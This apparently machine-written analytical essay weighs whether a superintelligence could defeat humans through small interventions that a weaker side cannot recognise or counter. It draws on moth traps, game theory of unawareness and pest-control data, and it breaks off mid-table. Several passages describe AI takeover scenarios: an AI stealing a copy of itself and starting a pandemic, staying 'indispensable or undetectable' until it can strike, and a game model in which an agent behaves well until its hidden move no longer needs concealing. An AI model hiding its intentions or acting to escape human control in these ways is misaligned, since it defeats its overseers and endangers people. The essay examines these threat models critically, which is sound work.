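# Can a more capable agent find small interventions that a weaker adversary cannot counter?

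## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that a much more intelligent agent could defeat its opponents with little effort by finding a small action that exploits a weakness they do not know they have, and that they would notice too late to respond. The usual illustration is pest control with synthetic scents and sterile males, which insects cannot recognise as weapons. Critics reply that such weaknesses may not exist, that weaker parties adapt, and that intelligence is not the same as control. The dispute matters most for superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

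Neil (2023) gives a compact version of the argument in *The smallest possible button*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where members often debate AI risk. The essay begins with Neil shopping for moth traps, which are strips of card that carry glue and a synthetic copy of the scent female moths give off. Males fly to the scent and stick, and the surviving females produce no larvae without them. Neil reports that he got rid of three quarters of the moths in the house in less than a day, with a couple of dollars and a minute's work, though this doesn't show how well such traps work in general.

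The trap works because somebody knew that male moths instinctively follow that scent. Neil estimates that the instinct is 250 million years old, and until chemists learned to copy the scent, following it was nearly always the right thing for a male moth to do. Neil generalizes that the more an agent knows, the smaller the "button" it has to press to get a given result. A moth cannot grasp what a synthetic pheromone is, or that it is dying because its food is somebody's clothes. Neil thinks people would be in the same position relative to a superintelligence, which would have its own equivalents of the scent readily available.

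Neil concedes that with enough moths in a big enough house, a few males will ignore the scent, find females some other way and father the next generation. Evolution can do this without understanding, given enough moths and time, and Neil notes that cancers, viruses and insects exposed to pesticide escape in the same way. A commenter, Metacelsus, added that cockroaches have evolved to taste sugar as bitter because people bait traps with it. Neil's answer is to act in "one fell swoop", leaving no survivors to adapt. The examples are mass vaccination against smallpox, chemotherapy, and the gene drive, an engineered stretch of DNA that nearly all offspring inherit and that therefore spreads through a wild population. In Neil's account, people's methods for fighting moths have advanced to somewhere between the trap and the gene drive, and a machine would make the same progress faster.

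The essay is inconsistent on this point. Neil first presents the decisive blow as more brute force, the opposite of a targeted attack. Another commenter, vitaliya, then pointed out that people already have several foolproof ways to kill every moth in a house, such as heating it to several hundred degrees or setting off a small nuclear warhead, but don't use them because they would destroy the house too. Neil replied that the interesting case is an intervention that kills all the moths and harms nothing else. A strip of card falls far short of that, since the trap is well targeted but has not endangered moths as a species.

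### Capability, leverage, narrowness, counters

The moth story runs together several things that can come apart.

Capability is how well an agent finds actions that achieve its goals, not counting its resources or authority. If two cooks have the same half-empty fridge, the one who makes the better dinner is more capable. Filling the other cook's fridge would improve that cook's dinner but not their capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems between capabilities and "affordances", the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available. For example, a system may be able to negotiate by email but have no access to an email account. The capability gap is the difference in capability between two opposed agents. If it included resources, the claim would be true but uninteresting, because an agent that already commands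 the army does not need a small intervention.

Leverage is the size of an intervention's effect compared with the effort, material and access it needs. For example, closing the valve under a sink has high leverage because a quarter-turn stops a flood that an hour of mopping would not. A narrow intervention targets one feature and leaves most other things untouched, like a lawn treatment that kills dandelions but not grass.

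People who use the moth analogy tend to treat leverage and narrowness as one property. A match dropped in a dry forest has enormous leverage, but its effect isn't narrow. An agent that is short of resources needs leverage, but it needs narrowness only if it wants to keep something nearby, as Neil wants to keep the house. An agent with no stake in the house could use the match, so the moth trap may be a misleading picture of what a hostile and indifferent opponent would look for.

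A counter is anything that stops, weakens or reverses an intervention, whether or not the person using it understands the attack. For example, someone can counter a malicious program by wiping their laptop and reinstalling everything, without ever learning what the program was. The argument must therefore show that the weaker adversary cannot counter the intervention, which takes more than showing that they cannot understand it.

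### The five conditions

The claim is that an agent far more capable than its opponent can find a high-leverage intervention that the opponent cannot counter. This is true in a particular conflict only if five conditions all hold.

| Condition | What it requires | In the case of the moth |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An effective small intervention exists | Males follow a scent that a cheap chemical can imitate |
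| Discovery | The stronger agent can find it | Chemists identified the scent and learned to make it |
| Execution | The stronger agent can carry it out | Card, glue and scent cost a couple of dollars |
| Surprise | The target does not see or grasp it in time | A male moth cannot tell the trap from a female |
| No recovery | The target cannot adapt afterwards | True of the moths in one house; false, as Neil concedes, of enough moths over enough time |

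The claim holds only if a small intervention that would do the job exists, because even a perfect searcher can't find one that doesn't. In a comment under the essay, a reader called dr_s wrote that "the buttons have to exist", and that nothing guarantees they do at every scale and for arbitrarily difficult tasks. dr_s did not think human intelligence was anywhere near a ceiling, but argued that the answer depends more on what kind of world this is than on intelligence itself, and that the practical limits are hard to guess.

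Two cases from the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) also show that intelligence has no bearing on which physical reactions are possible. In 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because the lithium-7 in the device, which they had assumed was inert, fed the reaction. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and had correctly concluded that it would not.

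Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, defines a "recipe for ruin" as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy and that could end humanity, or kill more than about 90 per cent of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such recipes exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nobody yet knows of one, but Nielsen thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would find some. Nielsen grants that well-informed people have quite different intuitions about this, and that these depend heavily on their professional background.

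Discovery is a separate hurdle from existence, and Nielsen treats it as one. A recipe could be latent in nature and take human scientists centuries to find, or never be found. A superintelligence would change the speed of the search. Neil's follow-up essay, *AI as a natural disaster*, blurs existence and discovery. Neil imagines an infinite library that holds every possible book, including, "by definition", a flawless plan for taking over the world. But the library guarantees only that the text exists, and if no flawless plan is possible, every book that claims to contain one is wrong somewhere. Neil more or less admits this in a footnote that lists his assumptions: the deadly string of words exists, the AI could find it almost at once, and nobody could stop the AI while it searched. He adds there that each new safeguard makes the winning plan more complex, so finding it takes a more intelligent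 searcher. Defenders can therefore make discovery harder without knowing what the attack would be.

An agent that has found a plan must still be able to carry it out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a fictional AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that people could put obstacles in Sable's way. AI companies and the laboratories could both tighten their security. Kraus's general point, that intelligence is not the same as power, applies most to this condition.

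The need for surprise is less obvious, since many attacks succeed against people who see them coming, but it follows from the intervention being small. Overwhelming force can work even when the target understands it, whereas a small intervention leaves most of the target's strength in place until it takes effect, and a target that understands what is happening can use that strength to respond. Kraus suggests that people might detect such an intervention by having cheap, fast AI models check a more advanced system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Rob Bensinger, the main writer of MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), instead expects that a superintelligent adversary would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could strike decisively.

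The remaining condition is that the adversary does not recover. If the survivors adapt, the trapmaker has to find a second scent, then a third, and a small one-time effort becomes a continuing one. Neil meets this condition with a decisive blow, but this makes the existence condition harder to satisfy, because presumably far fewer interventions finish an opponent than hurt one. The claim therefore has to specify the goal. For example, people can rid a wardrobe of moths with a bit of card, but they can't wipe out the species that way.

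### Multiplying the conditions

Assigning a probability to each condition and multiplying can make almost any claim look improbable if the list of conditions is long enough. With five conditions at 95 per cent each, the claim holds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. At 70 per cent each, the probability is about 17 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a well-known example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets implied 75 per cent.

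The mistake was to treat each stage as a fresh coin toss. What the calculation needs is the chance of each condition *given that the earlier ones hold*:

P(success) = P(existence) × P(discovery | existence) × P(execution | both) × P(surprise | all three) × P(no recovery | all four)

The later conditions could be a good deal more likely than they look in isolation, because they share a cause, the capability gap. Learning that one holds should therefore raise the estimate for the others. For example, an agent that has found an opening no human ever noticed may also be able to hide its preparations. This reasoning applies less well to whether such an opening exists, which depends on the world rather than the agent.

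The agent may also have more than one intervention to try. Bensinger argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and that "only one of them needs to work". If each of twenty attempts has a 5 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64 per cent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, so that they all succeed or all fail, it stays at 5 per cent. A failed attempt may also alert the target and spoil the surprise for the rest. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look likelier than it is. The five conditions are best used to locate a disagreement, because a probability calculated from them could easily be too high or too low.

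### How strong a claim?

People who argue about moth traps are often defending or attacking different claims.

The weakest version of the claim is that small, uncounterable interventions are *sometimes possible*, meaning that all five conditions hold for at least one pair of unequal agents and at least one goal. One good example proves this, and the moths in Neil's house would probably do, but this version implies nothing about people.

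A stronger version of the claim is that such interventions are *likely when the capability gap is large*. Because this describes a tendency, it needs a different kind of evidence, namely a record of many unequal contests that includes the more capable side's failures. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for superintelligence, cites conquests as support. Pizarro, with a few hundred men, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa during a civil war and an epidemic, then took apart the command structure of an empire of millions. The essay concludes that a small, cognitively superior force needs only to capture "a few critical levers of power". That may be true, but a list of successes cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because it leaves out the expeditions that failed.

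The strongest version of the claim is that success is *near certain for a superintelligence*. MIRI holds something close to this. Bensinger writes that people could anticipate a hundred novel lines of attack and "still not have scratched the surface". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction, if governments do not respond aggressively, at upward of 90 per cent. That estimate also depends on someone building such a system and on its having the wrong goals, so their confidence that it could win must be at least as high. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant chapter of their book "We'd Lose", although the online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter or contain a superintelligence as "a dicey affair". Kraus regards the outcome as an open question.

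The version of the claim that the AI-risk argument needs depends on the argument's conclusion. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" requires the near-certain version, or some other equally reliable way to defeat people. The case for caution requires much less. Kraus, who rejects the near-certainty, still thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. Neil says the same of a 1 per cent chance, which amounts to 83 million expected deaths with 8.3 billion people alive. A modest probability is therefore enough to justify worry, provided it is the probability that a superintelligence would defeat people. The sometimes-possible version does not provide that probability, because it could be true even if a superintelligence had no such opening against people.

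Some arguments for AI risk do not need small interventions. MIRI's core reason for expecting defeat is technological. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, fitting about two hundred years of thought into each week. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, does not even assume superintelligence. It supposes AI systems about as capable as skilled humans, and estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce equal to 5 or 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money, buy more hardware and multiply. If they won, they would do so by outnumbering everyone else and having more resources.

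## What does it mean to act where an opponent cannot see?

A moth trap works only because the moth does not know what it is, whereas an army of copied workers could win with everybody watching. Neil describes this difference in terms of geometry. He says the small buttons lie on "a whole other dimension" from the one where the enemy operates, and a superintelligence would operate a dimension above people. Some readers took the image literally. One recalled a spider scurrying under leaves until a spider wasp dropped through a gap and killed it within a second. But the reader added that flying uses energy and exposes insects to webs, which are flat, so the extra dimension does not guarantee a win. When the discussion turned to four-dimensional spider wasps, Neil said he didn't see how anyone could talk about them productively.

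The metaphor covers three different failures. An act can be *unseen*, meaning that the target does not perceive it, as when a chess player switches two pieces while the opponent is looking away. It can be *unrecognised*, meaning that the target perceives it but does not take it for a threat. The male moth smells the scent and still approaches, and a rat will eat a slow poison because nothing bad happens at the time. Or it can be *unanswerable*, meaning that the target knows it is in trouble but has no counter, like the dozen or so moths Neil found in his trap, alive and squirming but with ruined wings and unable to escape.

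Better instruments help an opponent detect acts it would otherwise not see, and better knowledge helps it recognise acts it sees but does not understand. Neither helps an opponent that is physically unable to respond, such as a moth stuck in glue.

Exploiting such a failure does not take much intelligence. A commenter mentioned *Mastophora hutchinsoni*, a spider that catches moths by imitating the female's scent. It evolved the same trick the chemists found, without understanding pheromones. An attack that its victim cannot recognise is therefore weak evidence of a capability gap, and the less capable side may have such attacks too.

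### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

How much room an opponent has for such acts depends on the setting. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its options are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let us easily rule out particular outcomes. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition, since a child can learn every strategy that matters and we can rule out a loss for a careful player.

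Arbital's entry *rich domain* places examples on a spectrum: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical go because "logical" means that only the board and the legal moves exist, whereas a real game also includes an opponent with money, a temper and a body.

The entry *real is rich* makes the same point with a list of ways to win a real-world game of chess. A player can choose a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent. The player can also annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, shoot them, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. In the most elaborate case, a chess program makes badly designed circuits act as a radio, connects to a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent. That agent invents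 molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the universe to look as if the program had won.

The list shows that there are many options, but not that they would work. Bribery has a long record, while the nanotechnology route has none. Several items, such as the shooting, are visible to everyone. A working note in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a fuller copy of the same entry, adds that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but an AI presumably could not isolate any effect of that pull that it could control. Almost everything in the real world affects almost everything else, but very little of that influence is useful for steering.

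An agent is cognitively uncontainable if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. Something can be unpredictable without being uncontainable, although Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, treats uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI. For example, we can list every outcome of a roulette wheel even though we cannot predict which one will come up. An agent is more worrying if we cannot list everything it might do.

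Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability*, on Arbital, gives a perfect tic-tac-toe player as an example of a containable agent, because it can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. This holds as long as the player is limited to moves in the game. If it can use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face, it has strategies beyond the nine squares. Yudkowsky also allows for an agent that is *less* competent than people overall but still uncontainable, because it searches a part of the space that people handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. An agent can therefore surprise us without being more capable than we are, and we would need a further argument to conclude that it would beat us just because we cannot list what it might do.

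In the strong form, the agent knows facts that we lack and can use them to build strategies that we would not expect to succeed even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century trying to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or running machine, they would see no reason to expect it to cool anything. A companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, sets the story a century earlier and identifies the missing knowledge as the relation between pressure and temperature and the use of electricity to drive a compressor. Without that knowledge, even someone who hit on the exact blueprint by luck would not expect it to work.

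That entry gives arguments on both sides. People keep finding surprising ways to exploit human psychology, so more probably remain. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were *Homo sapiens*, so it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. On the other side, some domains look thoroughly known. For example, chemists are confident that no agent could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. We also see no aliens, which is weak evidence that physics contains no undiscovered trick, such as faster-than-light travel, that would have let them spread everywhere.

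The air conditioner example supports less than it first appears to. People in the 20th century could design the machine because they had inherited centuries of experiments, not because they had better brains. The example therefore shows what a gap in *knowledge* can do, but leaves open how much of that knowledge an agent could obtain by thinking. The sketch would also baffle an 11th-century householder only until somebody switched the machine on and the householder felt the cold air. An attack, by contrast, has to stay unrecognised while it operates or finish before recognising it would help the opponent.

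The claim that "almost all real-world domains are rich" is too vague to use, so Yudkowsky puts a number on it. He says people should assign at least a 1/3 probability to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable whenever its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle", roughly a machine that can only report what is provable from the standard axioms of set theory. He does not derive the figure. It seems a sensible rule for engineers, since a designer who wrongly assumes that the machine has few options may not get to correct the mistake. But the figure is the probability that we failed to list the agent's moves, and the probability that an uncontainable agent wins could be higher or lower.

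### What the unaware player loses

In game theory, a player is unaware of a move if the possibility has never come to mind, which is different from thinking the move unlikely. Ordinary game theory allows a player to be unsure of nearly anything, including the other side's payoffs, but assumes the player has thought of every move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that this assumption often fails. An army may have technology its enemy has never conceived of, and "sleazy companies" count on customers not knowing that they can complain.

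An invented example shows what is lost this way. A jeweller can spend money on locks and bars, or take the trouble to move most of the stock to a bank vault every night. The numbers are the jeweller's payoffs, and the burglar wants them as low as possible.

| | Burglar tries the door | Burglar tries the window | Burglar uses a method the jeweller has never conceived of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks and bars | 8 | 6 | 0 |
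| Bank vault | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The unaware jeweller knows only about the door and the window. Locks work better than the vault against both, so she buys locks and expects at least 6. The burglar uses a method she doesn't know about, and she gets 0. A fully informed jeweller would see that this method is the burglar's best option whatever she chooses, so she would use the vault and get 4.

Her payoff is thus 6 points lower than she expected. Of the five conditions, existence accounts for 2 of those points, which she would lose even if she knew all about the method. Surprise accounts for the other 4, which she loses because she is unaware of it.

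Now suppose that she still cannot imagine the method but suspects, with probability q, that the burglar has one. She guesses that locks would be worthless against it and that the vault would still save 4. Her expected payoffs are:

Locks: 6(1 − q) + 0q = 6 − 6q

Vault: 5(1 − q) + 4q = 5 − q

The vault is her best choice once q, the probability she gives to something being missing from her list, is above 1/5. This holds even though she has learned nothing about what is missing. If the list is in fact complete, choosing the vault leaves her one point worse off.

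This works only because she has a defence that does not depend on the details of the attack. If the vault saves an amount v against the unknown method, she should switch when q, the probability she gives that method, exceeds 1/(1 + v). That threshold is one half when v = 1 and rises to certainty when v = 0, because then nothing she can do would help against the unknown method. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about v, or whether measures such as isolation, backups and reserves would still help against an attack that nobody foresaw.

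Halpern and Rêgo model such suspicions with a "virtual" move. The player adds a blank move to her picture of the game and attaches her best guess about what would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which looks ahead to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. They also suggest that an army may be more willing to make peace if it suspects the enemy has a weapon it doesn't know about, and that a person may put off a decision in the hope of learning about more options.

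Someone who is unaware of a possibility can behave differently from someone who gives it a probability of zero, as Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) show in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*. In their example, a decision-maker must choose between two policies, each right for one state of the world. An expert who has seen the state advises her. Both lose 1 if the policy is wrong, and the expert would lose a further 10 by lying. The decision-maker has only ever conceived of the first state, and the expert recommends the policy for the second. If she had thought of the second state but given it a probability of zero, she would reason that the expert had no motive to lie, change her mind and choose correctly. Because she is unaware of it, she cannot think of any state in which the advice makes sense. She concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally, ignores the advice and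 loses 1. Heifetz and colleagues add that a surprised person may also settle on a wrong explanation, such as that the expert is working against her.

Real unawareness is attractive to an attacker because the victim can receive the evidence and still be unable to use it. But it is probably rarer among people than neglect. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) argues that the Allies lost France in 1940 partly because they planned against a single German course of action. Their generals knew that an army can attack by more than one route. They were closer to dismissing a possibility than to lacking the concept of it, and people who dismiss a possibility can respond to a warning if it comes early enough.

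A hidden move can also harm the player who has it. In the main example from Halpern and Rêgo, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue and let B choose between two moves. One gives A 2 and B 3, and the other gives A 0 and B 2. If A has never conceived of B's better move, A expects 0 from continuing and stops. A then gets one point less, and B two points less, than if A had known of the move. The same loss can occur even when both players know every move. If A believes with probability p that B has overlooked the better move, A expects 2(1 − p) from continuing and stops once p is above 1/2.

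Yossi Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020) gives an example that applies more directly to a confident attacker. Alice has an action that she believes is secret. If Bob did not know about it, she could expect him to make a choice that lets her get 4. But Bob has heard about it, and he knows that she thinks he hasn't. He prepares for the secret action and she gets 0, when ordinary play with everything in the open would have given her 2. The stronger agent therefore needs both a hidden move and an accurate belief about what the other side knows.

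Feinberg also shows why an agent might save such a move. Two players meet ten times, and each wrongly believes that the other has never thought of cheating. Each player gets 2 a round when both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 3. But the first time someone cheats, the other player learns that cheating is possible, and both get nothing for the rest of the game. A player who waits until the last round to cheat expects 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. Cheating in the ninth round would bring 19, and cheating earlier would bring less. Because using a hidden move reveals it to the opponent, an agent that understands this will behave well until it no longer needs the opponent to be unaware of the move.

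### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence even if they cannot list its options. Their example, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the chess program Stockfish 17. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. They say the same is true of AIs in the real world. As an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to foresee exactly what it will do but easier to foresee that it will achieve its goal.

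Arbital's longer account, *Vingean uncertainty*, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The account explains how someone can predict the result of a game without knowing the moves that produce it. Suppose that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue is an imaginary program that picks its moves at random with exactly those chances. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, you infer that you missed something, whereas if RandomBlue makes it, you infer that the move is bad. You expect to lose to Deep Blue because you know how it selects moves,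 even though you cannot work out the moves yourself.

The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the agent wants the outcome, is better than its opponent in this domain, and can reach the outcome. All three hold when Stockfish plays chess against an amateur from the normal starting position. In tic-tac-toe, a win against a competent player is out of reach, so the right forecast is a draw, and *Vingean uncertainty* accordingly makes an exception for very simple, closed domains. The forecast for Stockfish also changes if it starts without its queen. An AI trying to make gold by mixing lead with ordinary reagents would fail, however intelligent it was. The argument therefore cannot establish the existence condition, since it assumes that there is a way to win.

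People now predict without thinking that the better chess player will win, and that forecast rests on decades of games, all under the same rules and from the same starting position. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives part of this history. Programs first beat club players in the 1960s. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet the computer scientists John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost one game, the first a master ever lost to a machine. By 1981 a program had a master's rating. The bet tested when machines would become good at chess, not whether the better player wins.

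No such record exists for contests between people and a superintelligence, and the two sides would not start from equal positions. A defender of the argument can answer that forecasts from one domain can apply to another. Most people would back an adult against a six-year-old at a board game invented that morning, even with no record to consult. That seems right, and it supports a tendency for more capable players to win unfamiliar contests. The tendency is less helpful for forecasting when one side also starts with more material, or when nobody knows whether the position can be won.

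### Can anyone check the claim?

Critics can object that a claim about methods nobody can imagine is untestable. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky and Soares's work "fundamentally untestable" and closer to theology than to science, because it reasons at length about ideal, immensely powerful beings that do not exist. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since they are defending their own work at an AI company. Their main target is the claim that AIs will have alien motives, but their objection applies just as well to claims about unimaginable attacks.

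*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, also calls the argument circular because its definition of intelligence already contains the conclusion. If "superintelligent" means "reliably gets what it wants", a superintelligence would win by definition, and we learn nothing from that prediction about any machine that somebody might build. We can avoid this circularity by measuring capability separately, on tasks that do not involve defeating anybody, and then testing how well it predicts victory.

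The LessWrong post *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes a related complaint, that if you cut off one road to extinction "a new one will pop up". Cognitive uncontainability makes this problem worse because it predicts that people will fail to think of the winning method, so their failure to find one cannot count against it.

One commenter on the post replied that evidence can change the probability of a claim even if the claim is strictly unfalsifiable. The claim that some decisive opening requires few resources is an example, since one success would prove it but no number of failed searches could refute it. Failed searches lower its probability by an amount that depends on the searcher. If the probability starts at 50 per cent and a search would find an existing opening 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If the search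 would find it only 5 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 49 per cent. So the critics are right that human failure to imagine an attack shouldn't reassure anyone much, but wrong if they infer that nothing could, because a thorough search by a much stronger machine that also found nothing would be much more reassuring.

The claim can also be tested at smaller capability gaps. Barnett and colleagues argue that power comes in degrees. Microsoft is hard to shut off but cannot take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range. If so, there will be contests to observe. In a fair test, defenders would first list every kind of attack they can think of, then face a more capable agent and sort its successful attacks. Some will be on the list, and others will be missing from it but obvious to the defenders once they see the plan. If the strong form of uncontainability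 is true, there will also be plans that experts examine beforehand, rate as useless and then lose to.

The claim would gain support if the number of such plans grew with the capability gap, if the plans still needed few resources, and if they kept working against defenders with more resources and general precautions. It would lose support if gains in capability brought fewer and fewer new openings, if nearly all the winning attacks were on the defenders' list, or if isolation and backups stopped the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object to relying on a reassuring result. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they argue that people can test their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but need them to work afterwards. That objection limits how far anyone can extrapolate from a reassuring result, and it applies equally to a worrying one, because a run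 of victories by moderately superior agents in small contests would not prove that a vastly superior agent could defeat everybody.

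## How have people beaten insects with small, targeted means?

Entomologists have been trying to control insect pests for more than a century, and they have counted their failures as well as their successes. People are far more capable than insects, and the insects never learn what people are doing to them. If an opponent's failure to recognise an attack were enough to ensure an easy victory, pest control should take little effort.

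### Moth traps and the males they miss

Neil's trap catches only males, and he expects the females left behind to produce no larvae. That depends on how many males the trap misses. Rhainds (2024), in *Mass Trapping Lepidopteran Pests with Light Traps*, says that removing males is unlikely to bring mating anywhere near zero, because one male can inseminate several females. Trematerra and Colacci (2019), in *Recent Advances in Management by Pheromones of Thaumetopoea Moths in Urban Parks*, say that reducing a moth population requires catching 80 to 95 per cent of the males. Neil's figure of three quarters in a day would fall just short of that, although a trap left in place keeps catching males.

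The trap has to catch a very large share of the males because each survivor can mate with several females. Suppose there are equal numbers of males and females, and each male can fertilise five females. If the trap catches 80 per cent of the males, the rest can still fertilise every female. If it catches 90 per cent, half the females go unmated, but a population that would otherwise multiply fivefold in a generation still grows to two and a half times its size. To stop that growth, the trap has to catch 96 per cent of the males. The real figure varies with the species, and in a sparse population the surviving males may not find five females each.

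Trematerra's group tested mass trapping in a pine wood on Italy's Adriatic coast. They hung ten traps in one hectare for two summers, left another hectare untreated, and counted the silk nests where pine processionary moth caterpillars spend the winter. In the trapped hectare, nests per tree fell from 0.71 to 0.08 after one year and 0.04 after two, a drop of 94 per cent. In the untreated hectare, they fell from 0.87 to 0.16, a drop of about 80 per cent.

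If nests in the trapped hectare had declined at the same rate as in the neighbouring untreated one, about 0.13 per tree would have remained, so the traps may have cut the number by a further 70 per cent or so. That estimate is based on only one trapped plot and one untreated plot. Something besides trapping was also reducing the moths, since the count of males in the untreated hectare fell from 476 in 2017 to 14 in 2018. An earlier Italian trial used twice as many traps per hectare and found no significant drop in nests. Trematerra and Colacci suggest that the coastal wood helped, because the females of this species don't travel far and the wood's shape let few moths in from outside.

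Growers have had more success using the same scent to confuse males than to catch them. In mating disruption, they release so much synthetic pheromone that males have trouble finding females. On Goritsa Hill in Greece, researchers spread about 20 grams of it per hectare in small drops of paste. In the second winter they counted 14 nests in the treated plot and 564 in the untreated one. *What Can We Learn from Dissecting Tortricid Females* (Knight, Preti and Basoalto, 2025) reports that growers use mating disruption on more than a million hectares, much of it orchards and vineyards. Many of them also spray insecticide, so nobody knows exactly how much of the protection comes from the scent, but 20 grams per hectare is still the kind of small intervention Neil had in mind.

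The scent does not protect against females that have already mated and fly in from neighbouring land. Knight and colleagues say that researchers recognise this problem but have not measured it well, and that many trials used plots of two hectares or less, often surrounded by untreated crops. The most successful programmes covered large areas belonging to many growers, so few mated females could reach the middle. They also had government money, good organisation, and managers who found and removed the worst sources of moths. The small plots used the same chemistry, so the large programmes did better because of their scale and management.

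Pheromones have a reputation for working best when the pest is scarce, and *Latest Developments in Insect Sex Pheromone Research* (Rizvi, George and colleagues, 2021) credits them with "tremendous success" against low-density populations. Knight and colleagues think people misunderstand the reason. A dense population does more damage because it has more females laying eggs, even though about the same proportion of them mate. In data from 180 traps for codling moths, an apple pest, that proportion barely changed over a tenfold range of density.

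Catching egg-carrying females would help more than catching males, and lamps catch both sexes. But lamps also attract many other kinds of insect, including the beetles and lacewings that eat pests, so a grower who switches from scent traps to light traps can catch females but targets the pest less precisely. Rhainds found that nearly all the published trials of light traps reported less crop damage. He warns that failed trials may have gone unpublished, and that the traps often cost far more than the crop they saved was worth.

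### Sterile males and Knipling's model

Males that mate with several females hinder trapping but help the sterile insect technique. In this technique, a factory breeds the pest in enormous numbers, sterilises the insects with radiation and releases them among the wild ones. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch. The technique works especially well against the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, where the larvae eat living flesh. The female mates only once, so mating with a sterile male ends her chance of reproducing, and one sterile male can mate with several females.

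In the 1950s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), worked out how many sterile males a campaign would need. Let N(t) be the number of wild males in generation t, with an equal number of wild females. Let r be the factor by which the population would multiply in a generation if nobody interfered, and let S be the number of effective sterile males present in each generation. If females mate at random, a share N/(N + S) of them mate with a fertile male. Only those females leave offspring, so

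N(t+1) = r · N(t) · N(t) / (N(t) + S)

"Effective" means that the sterile males compete for females as well as wild males do, and factory-bred males rarely do. *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019) therefore gives the fertile share as W/(cS + W), where W is the number of wild males, S is now the number of sterile males actually released, and c is a competitiveness score between 0 and 1. If c is 0.1, the factory has to release ten sterile males to get the effect of one fully competitive male.

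The table starts with 1 million wild males and r = 5, and compares two sizes of release against an insecticide that kills 90 per cent of every generation.

| Generation | 9 million sterile males each time | 3 million sterile males each time | Insecticide killing 90% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
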